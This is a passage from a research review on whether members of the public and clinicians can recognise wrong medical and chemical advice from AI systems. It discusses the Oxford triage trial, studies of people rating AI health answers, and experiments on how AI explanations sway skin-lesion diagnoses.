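No study appears to have directly measured how well lay people check chemical advice. The bromide case involves one person and has no chat log. The student studies either count errors without counting false alarms, use only correct answers, or ask for general impressions. Students also know more chemistry than most of the public, yet *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, lists teaching them to recognise invented reactions as an open challenge.

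Lavinda suggests testing learners next, and her method could also work with the public. Researchers would write correct advice on subjects such as cleaning products, food additives and hobby chemistry, then change one fact in half of the copies. Each reader would see a mixture of correct and altered advice on different subjects and decide whether to follow it, reject it or ask someone, without having to carry it out. Some pairs should change only the purpose of the advice, such as using sodium bromide to treat a hot tub in one version and to season food in the other.

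Even a small study would be informative. If half of all readers would reject a particular piece of wrong advice, a random sample of 100 would usually estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. Letting a random half of them search the web would show whether readers fail to reject the advice because they lack information or because they do not think to look for it.

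## Members of the public asking for and rating medical advice

Researchers have tested how lay people handle AI advice much more directly in medicine than in chemistry. In a Gallup poll from late 2025, described in Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?*, roughly a quarter of American adults said they had used an AI tool for health questions.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two invented medical cases each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose which of five options they needed (self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and name the medical conditions on which they based their choice.

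Three doctors wrote the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants who named at least one listed condition counted as right, even if they also named wrong ones. Each case included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

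The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups had to use a chatbot, each running a different model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and participants did not know which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

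The researchers also gave the full cases straight to the models, with no person in between:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
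| Participant picks the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right service in 56.3%.

The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users did. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the control group did better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did. News reports such as the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Study* (2026) said that chatbot users did no better than the control group, which is accurate for the choice of service but understates the result for conditions, where chatbot users did worse.

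Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer disappeared

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Those details matter because a stomach ache has many possible causes, but attacks of pain under the right ribs suggest gallstones.

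The best-known example of an answer changing with the wording involves the bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues note that only the participant sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. The model therefore had some reason to answer differently, and the other participant had left out this detail without knowing it was important. The two also described the pain differently, and Newsmax contrasts their phrases, "worst headache ever" and "terrible". The advice to lie down was wrong on either description, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention.

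The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message, although the trip there had little to do with the case. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list, so participants had to pick from a mixture of good and bad suggestions. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Someone who picked at random from the suggestions would be right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

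A few participants did try to check the advice. One held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model suggested, since a wrong diagnosis may not explain a symptom left out of the prompt. Another corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone. Others judged the advice by how the AI came across, including one who said it "seemed pretty confident".

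### Failed communication and failed checking

The rates at which relevant conditions were named give a rough idea of how much each problem contributed. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full text, but in only about 69% of conversations, a drop of 26 percentage points, because participants left things out or models misinterpreted them. Participants named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points, so more than half of the total drop came after a model had already named a relevant condition.

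Failed verification probably doesn't explain all of the second drop. Some participants may have skimmed past the right condition, or left it out because it hadn't affected their choice of service. The trial didn't record whether they considered a suggestion and rejected it. But some participants probably already knew the right condition and named it when the chatbot hadn't. If so, more than 34 points' worth of correct suggestions went unused. Failed verification could explain at most a little over half of the gap, and the trial's data don't establish a minimum.

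CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. Physicians ask about symptoms because patients often don't know which ones matter, so "error" seems a harsh word.

The choice of service is a different problem, because the models were often wrong even when given the full case. A participant who gave the model every detail and copied its answer would still have chosen the wrong service 44% of the time. To do better, participants would have had to notice when the model was wrong.

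Tests without people did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different cases than people did. This is a reason for caution about the many newer studies without members of the public.

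### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. OpenAI told CNA that the models behind ChatGPT have become much better at health questions since the trial. Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI evaluation network at Stanford University, said that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using them will do any better.

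OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies overall. For some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. When a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, the advice on borderline cases often changed, usually towards less urgent care. This is worrying because the Oxford participants also tended to underestimate urgency.

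According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people are meant to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions, instead of relying on a single response. This is a fair point, since a chatbot that asks when a headache started might avoid the dark-room mistake. But a longer conversation helps only if the chatbot asks for the missing information. The Oxford participants could talk to their chatbots for as long as they liked, and most of those who started with too little information never added any.

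Other recent models have improved, but the problem remains. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended care that wasn't urgent enough and made some major safety errors.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is the closest thing to a new trial with the public. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared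 and confident about what to ask. This kind of design might reduce the communication problems seen at Oxford, but the study did not test whether people could recognise wrong advice.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. Its researchers plan a similar study in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax.

### Rating answers from doctors and from AI

At Oxford, participants had to get advice from a chatbot before they could judge it. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed people finished answers instead. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer the same questions. *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025.

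Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one. The 56% of answers that scored ten or more points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy. The low-accuracy group could therefore include answers that no physician had called inaccurate. For example, an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" would score nine points.

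The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and felt about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. People who can't tell whether a doctor or an AI wrote an answer may still notice a mistake in it.

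The second experiment is more useful here. Participants did not know where the answers came from, and imagined being the patient. They said whether each answer was valid, and rated the other statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Average response | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid (share saying yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
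| Answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Answer is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People were nearly as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the high-accuracy ones, and the differences in willingness were not statistically significant. If calling an answer invalid counts as rejecting it, participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, meaning they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

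The doctors' answers may have done badly because of how they were written. They were hasty forum posts, some full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually escapes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is to drain it with a tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was not guaranteed. A reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has little reason to prefer the doctor's answer, and GPT-3's may even sound more balanced. (Explanations have also misled lay people about skin diagnoses.)

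### Labels, and a problem with the reference standard

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned the label at random, and it had little effect on most ratings. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when told a doctor had written them, but the same label made no significant difference for the low-accuracy answers.

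Labels seemed to matter more to physicians. Six physicians who did not know the source rated the AI answers and the doctors' answers about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Three others who knew the source rated the AI answers lower on all three measures. Because the groups were different people, individual taste may have affected the ratings. But a generally strict physician would have marked down both kinds of answer, and this group marked down the AI answers in particular.

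The three physicians who knew the source were among the four who had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. If those three were biased against AI, some of the answers labeled low-accuracy were probably sound, and the lay participants who accepted them were less gullible than they appear.

### When people did notice wrong advice

A later study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), produced more encouraging results. Its 115 participants, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, were shown 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Each problem had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek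 a second opinion.

| Wrong advice about | Thought it inaccurate | Neutral | Thought it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |

Averaged over the five, participants recognised wrong advice as inaccurate 58% of the time and called accurate advice inaccurate 14% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 0.5 in the MIT experiment. Participants were also more willing to follow accurate advice, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for inaccurate advice.

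Differences in design could account for much of this. The MIT researchers used GPT-3 answers that were meant to be correct but that physicians doubted. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some of these were crude. The wrong heartburn answer told the user to "just ignore it" on the grounds that heartburn is never dangerous. The wrong headache answer sounds much more reasonable. It suggested eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, and more than a third of participants believed it.

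The topics also differed. Denecke and Gabarron picked problems they expected anyone to understand, whereas a HealthTap question could be about how medical marijuana interacts with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker.

The order of the exchanges probably helped as well. Everyone saw the three answers about each problem in a row, and the wrong one always came second. A participant who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack and needed an ambulance could compare the next answer with that. An alert participant might also have noticed that every third answer, starting with the second, was wrong. Participants recognized the last two wrong answers much more often than the first three, which would fit with learning as they went, although those two may simply have been worded more blatantly. In the MIT experiments, each participant got a random selection of answers and had no such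 help.

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants did best on heartburn, and chest pain was one of the two problems on which they did worst. These results don't support the study's suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for conditions that people know to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for ambiguous ones like heartburn. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without a clinician's review. This is a weaker reference standard than MIT's four physicians, though the heartburn answer can be judged without a panel.

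The 58% is best read as how often people notice a fairly obvious mistake about a familiar problem when they can compare it with better advice. The MIT figure of 13% is closer to the rate for subtle errors on unfamiliar subjects, but it is probably too low because some of the "low accuracy" answers weren't wrong.

### Tone and disclaimers

Denecke and Gabarron also varied the tone of the answers, but participants barely noticed. On average, they rated the tentative answers 5.0 out of 7 for sounding confident and the confident ones 4.9. Accuracy made a bigger difference to these ratings, with accurate answers averaging 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0. People may first decide whether they believe an answer, then describe the ones they believe as confident. If so, the Oxford participant who said they trusted an AI because it seemed confident may have trusted it before judging it confident.

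Disclaimers did not reliably make people more careful. Of those who read wrong advice about heartburn, which ended with a reminder that it was no substitute for a professional opinion, 88.7% said they would seek a second opinion. About 88% said the same after reading wrong advice about chest pain or a rash, which had no disclaimer. Only 50.4% said so after reading accurate advice about a rash, which did have a disclaimer. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more than the disclaimer, but the study can't properly separate their effects because the disclaimers varied in wording and the researchers did not test the same answer with and without one.

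Research on warnings often measures how much people trust AI instead of whether they can detect its errors. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), participants all read the same kinds of prepared health conversations, then reported how much they trusted language models and how confident they were about when to rely on them. A warning could lower trust in good and bad answers alike without helping people tell them apart.

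### How patients say they check

Outside experiments, patients can take their time and ask other people. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* that experiments with standard cases miss this because the participants don't live with the symptoms. They surveyed 115 people, mostly in the United States, who had a rare disease or a child with one. Many described careful habits, such as asking the AI for its sources and opening them, challenging its answers or comparing AI tools.

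Some of these checks are weaker than they seem. Kim and colleagues found that two AI tools can make the same mistake, so comparing their answers won't always reveal it. Asking for sources can produce more errors. One parent received references that mixed up authors, titles and journals.

Blease and colleagues report that 78.3% of the 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, but this includes 52 people who had never used AI for the disease. Only 23 respondents said they had discussed it. If all 23 were among the 63 users, 37% of users had done so. Fourteen of the 23 found the clinician supportive, and nine found the clinician sceptical.

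Only seven respondents reported any harm from AI advice, which is only partly reassuring because some errors are very hard to notice. One parent caught an AI mistaking a frameshift for a nonsense variant in a genetic report. A nonsense variant turns one three-letter "word" of a gene into a stop signal, while a frameshift adds or removes letters so that the words after it change too. Most parents would not know the difference, and the respondents were unusually well educated, as three-quarters had a university degree.

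Patients in China described using physicians and AI to check each other's advice. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people who had asked AI about symptoms, and surveyed another 546 who had also seen a health professional. One patient with stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the physician both attributed the pain to recent meals instead, and the patient then trusted the physician more.

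Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot is better evidence when the two opinions are independent. If a patient tells the chatbot what the doctor said and then asks whether it makes sense, the chatbot may do little more than restate the doctor's opinion in plainer words. That can still help the patient understand a diagnosis, which many interviewees valued, but it is a poor test of whether the diagnosis is right.

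Many of the people interviewed hid their use of AI from the physician and presented its suggestions as their own questions. One explained, "I was worried he'd think I didn't trust him". In another case, a dentist recommended pulling a patient's tooth because of a gum infection. The patient had learned from an AI that rinsing out the infected area might be an alternative, and the dentist agreed to try that first when the patient asked.

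The dentist could judge that suggestion without knowing where it came from. But a physician can check only the advice that a patient mentions, and the man with bromide poisoning at first mentioned none. Patients who told their physician about the AI generally said the physician responded well, so the fear of giving offence may be exaggerated.

Sometimes the AI and the physician disagreed. An AI suggested that one woman's radiating pain could be shingles, but her physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. The woman settled the disagreement by asking a second physician, who confirmed that shingles can cause this kind of pain, and she trusted the first physician less afterwards. But the first physician had good reason to rule out something more serious, and she could not have known from the disagreement alone whether to believe the physician or the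 AI.

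## How expertise changes the response to wrong AI diagnoses

Medical training ought to make a wrong diagnosis easier to notice. This is easy to test with skin diseases, because researchers can show photographs to people with any amount of training and compare their answers with confirmed diagnoses. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

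### Lay people telling melanoma from moles

The lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They first read a short lesson on the warning signs, such as an irregular border or several colours, and practised on two examples. The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained. They chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its usual accuracy.

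Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI's advice. The basic version gave only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it. The others added a heat map of the areas that most influenced the diagnosis, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. About half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The rest answered with the AI's answer visible from the start, then answered again after it disappeared. Only the first group gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the before-and-after comparison comes from them.

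With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each version:

| Version of the advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

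These figures come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, gives the same gain and loss for written explanations, rounded to 13 and 21, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published article.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who was right when the AI was wrong must have rejected its advice. For every 100 wrong AI diagnoses that came with a written explanation, people therefore rejected about 21 fewer than they would have on their own judgement. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because participants first gave the right answer and then abandoned it.

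Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 is about 7.7. If the gain from correct diagnoses and the loss from wrong ones did not change, written explanations would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The AI mainly helped people avoid mistaking moles for cancer, which would spare some of them a worrying wait for an appointment.

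When the AI is wrong, written explanations may be worse than a bare diagnosis, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the two versions was not significant when the AI was right or when it was wrong, and became significant only when the researchers combined both situations in a single test (p = 0.03). There is much stronger evidence that lay people followed the AI's mistakes, since their accuracy fell by at least 14 points with every version.

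### Why the explanations misled people

A classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V explained them. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons visible in the photograph, so when a diagnosis was wrong, they were in effect asking GPT-4V to make the best case for it.

In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is one of the warning signs that participants had just learned, and this kind of mole is often somewhat irregular, so someone who checked the sentence against the photograph could reasonably have agreed with it. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely contained invented features but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

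Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, with fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poorly rated written explanations than from poorly rated heat maps or similar photographs. When it was wrong, highly rated written explanations reduced their performance by about 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. An explanation can describe a photograph well and still support the wrong diagnosis, so readers can't judge the diagnosis by the quality of the description.

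When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people who read the explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

The researchers collected the lay data in spring 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model. They acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. The instructions told GPT-4V to give only reasons, so its output could not include objections to the classifier's diagnosis. If a newer model analyzed the photograph independently, its output might include a doubt about the diagnosis, which would give the reader some warning of the error.

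### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well an explanation enables a rater to judge whether an answer is correct. An explanation helps with this only if it makes right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to reject.

To measure it, they compare judgements made without the explanation and with it. The judgements without it sort the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the rater accepted (FP), wrong answers that the rater rejected (TN), right answers that the rater rejected (FN) and right answers that the rater accepted (TP). The score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups once the explanation is available:

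v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Here is an example with invented numbers, for 100 answers of which 90 are right:

| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Number of answers | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 0.6 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 0.8 |
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 1.0 |

The score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4, or 0.65. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would accepting every answer, since (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 is also 0.5.

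The same explanation looks much better when measured by ordinary accuracy. The rater judges 85 of the 100 answers correctly without it and 92 (1 + 3 + 8 + 80) with it. But the rater catches only four of the ten errors with the explanation, compared with five without it. Accuracy rises because the explanation leads the rater to accept more of the right answers. The lay people in the skin experiment were similarly more accurate overall but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

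Zhu and colleagues measured the score for seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, while OLMo2-7B, a small open model, often had the highest. The difference came mostly from the wrong answers, which suggests that stronger models make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly.

Training can have the same effect. Using school arithmetic problems, the researchers followed another small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training stages. After the stage that teaches a model to write answers people prefer, the raters' accuracy on wrong answers they had missed without the explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

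The raters in these tests were mostly other language models. They could reason before judging an answer on its own but had to give an immediate verdict when they saw the explanation, so a careful reader might catch more errors. Zhu and colleagues chose these settings because they best matched the judgements of 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics problems. Each student made eight judgements without the explanation and eight with it. They were right in 127 of 152 judgements (83.6%) without it and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with it. A difference of four judgements is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped people who could already solve the problems.

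Neither a clearer layout nor simpler language reliably improved the score, and making uncertain answers sound less confident barely changed it. Adding new information worked better. On mathematics questions, the score rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when the rewritten explanation included disagreements with other answers to the same question. On factual questions, it rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the false ones.

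None of these tests asked raters to judge a diagnosis from a photograph, but they suggest a weakness in the skin experiment. The similar photographs added information from other cases, but only from cases with the diagnosis the classifier had chosen. If it called a mole a melanoma, the participant saw three melanomas. Also showing the most similar photographs of moles might have given people a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that a system could show clinicians conflicting features when they disagree with it.

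### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The primary care physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to name the disease in each photograph, entering up to three diagnoses with help from a list of 445. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI gave the correct diagnosis about 79% of the time.

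Without help, physicians put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. With the AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%. When the AI was wrong, no version of its advice changed their accuracy much. The results do not establish the claim in the headline summary of Zewe's article that clinicians "caught AI errors".

Physicians had few right answers to lose when the AI was wrong. About 76 of them answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they saw an average of 2.5 wrong diagnoses each, or about 190 in total. If they got about 11.5% of those cases right on their own, they had only about 22 right answers to abandon, or five or six for each version of the advice. By the same calculation, the lay people had more than 400 right answers to abandon.

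Lay people who read written explanations gave about 30% fewer right answers than they otherwise would have (21.1 / 69.7). The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points, or one or two answers in the written-explanation group, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

Accuracy also doesn't capture much of the wrong advice that physicians might have followed. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is psoriasis, the AI suggests eczema, and the disease is Lyme. If the physician switches to eczema, the score stays the same because both answers are wrong. With 11.5% unaided accuracy, physicians would start with a wrong diagnosis in almost nine in ten cases. In the lay task, people who followed a wrong diagnosis always either gave up the right one or kept the same wrong one.

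Another difficulty is that the three answer boxes let an unsure physician keep the original diagnosis in first place and enter the AI's suggestion second. Wrong advice then leaves the first answer unchanged, even though the physician never decided that the advice was wrong.

Physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. When the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in at most 42% of cases (33 / 79), even assuming that all their correct first choices came from those cases. They left it out of their three diagnoses in at least a quarter of those cases. Some of this caution is sensible for someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. But a physician who is slow to adopt any suggestion will also resist bad ones, even without being able to tell them from good ones.

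The scores are low partly because people had to name a disease from a photograph alone, without a history or an examination. Lutton (2026) describes a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people naming skin conditions from photographs were right 7.9% of the time in the control group, 22.8% with an AI tool, and only 36.2% with a tool that relied on a panel of dermatologists. The physicians' task used different photographs, so the figures don't show which group was better, but unaided participants were rarely right in either experiment.

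Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AI misled physicians in earlier studies in other branches of medicine. They also cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which primary care physicians used a much weaker AI, with 47% accuracy on skin diseases. The gap between the physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin widened with this AI but narrowed with a better one. It may have widened because they adopted more of the weaker AI's mistakes on dark skin, where they were already less accurate. Physicians may therefore be less resistant to wrong AI diagnoses than Xu and colleagues' study suggests.

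### What explanations did for physicians and dermatologists

The explanations affected physicians differently. Their first-choice accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points with the diagnosis alone and about 18 with the diagnosis and a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

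Written explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. The opposite happened with lay people. The improvement is useful because a physician who knows when a diagnosis may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient.

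In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists an AI that explained its diagnoses using the kind of criteria dermatologists use themselves. The dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more than when they used an AI that gave no explanations.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) provides better evidence that explanations can help specialists. It tested 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation improved the scores of 34 dermatologists, lowered those of 20 and left 22 unchanged. However, these averages do not separate the cases where the AI was wrong.

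### Medical students and the "deferential" label

The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, so this comparison doesn't mix naming a disease with choosing between two options. Xu and colleagues compared the share of each group that was "deferential", meaning wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, this share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. The 95% confidence interval was 0.4 to 13.0 points, so the difference could be very small.

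Columbia DBMI describes resistance to wrong advice as having "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". That is a strong conclusion to draw from two groups. The label "deferential" is also a poor measure of deference, because people can receive it without following the AI if they are bad at the task. When the AI is wrong, a physician who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing two cases out of two and a 69% chance (0.885³) of misdiagnosing three out of three, so most physicians like this would be labeled deferential.

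A small difference in skill could explain the students' result. If students were right 8.5% of the time without help and physicians 11.5%, the share labelled deferential would be 5 to 7 points higher among students, even if nobody in either group followed the AI.

The same problem affects the finding that people labelled deferential performed worse before they saw the AI's advice. Among lay people, unaided accuracy was 65.8% for those with the label and 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This may well be true, but less skilled people would get the label more often even if everyone ignored the AI. Someone who guessed would then get it 25% of the time, compared with 9% for someone who was right 70% of the time.

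The student comparison therefore addresses the difference in tasks but does not settle the effect of skill. A direct measure would be how often students and physicians who had first given a different diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one. Since participants typed in their diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's, the researchers could probably calculate this from existing data.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

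The label is more useful for comparing the two orders of presentation. The researchers assigned people to an order at random, so skill should be about equal in the two groups, and a difference in the label between them is more likely to reflect the AI's influence.

When the AI's answer came first, the deferential share among lay people was higher with all four versions of the advice, by an average of 8.4 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for advice with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to AI errors.

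This result is worrying but rests on few people. With 153 physicians split across four versions and two orders, each combination had about 19, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four physicians. The AI's answer was no longer on the screen when the physicians made their final decision, so if the effect is real, hiding the answer doesn't undo its influence.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Answering first may still be worthwhile, because it records what the person thought before seeing the advice, so any disagreement with the AI is visible and can be investigated. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, and Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

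This would not be enough to protect lay people. The 21-point loss with written explanations came from participants who had already given their own answer. They could compare it with the AI's diagnosis but had no good way to decide which was right.

People and the AI tended to fail on different photographs, so disagreements between them are worth investigating. The AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when the disease looked unusual or the photograph contained something unexpected.

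### Drug advice and three levels of experience

Primary care physicians and medical students differ in many ways besides experience. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) instead had three physicians, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, check the same advice. The advice answered questions from the drug information service at Hannover Medical School in Germany, which advises other clinicians on topics such as interactions and doses.

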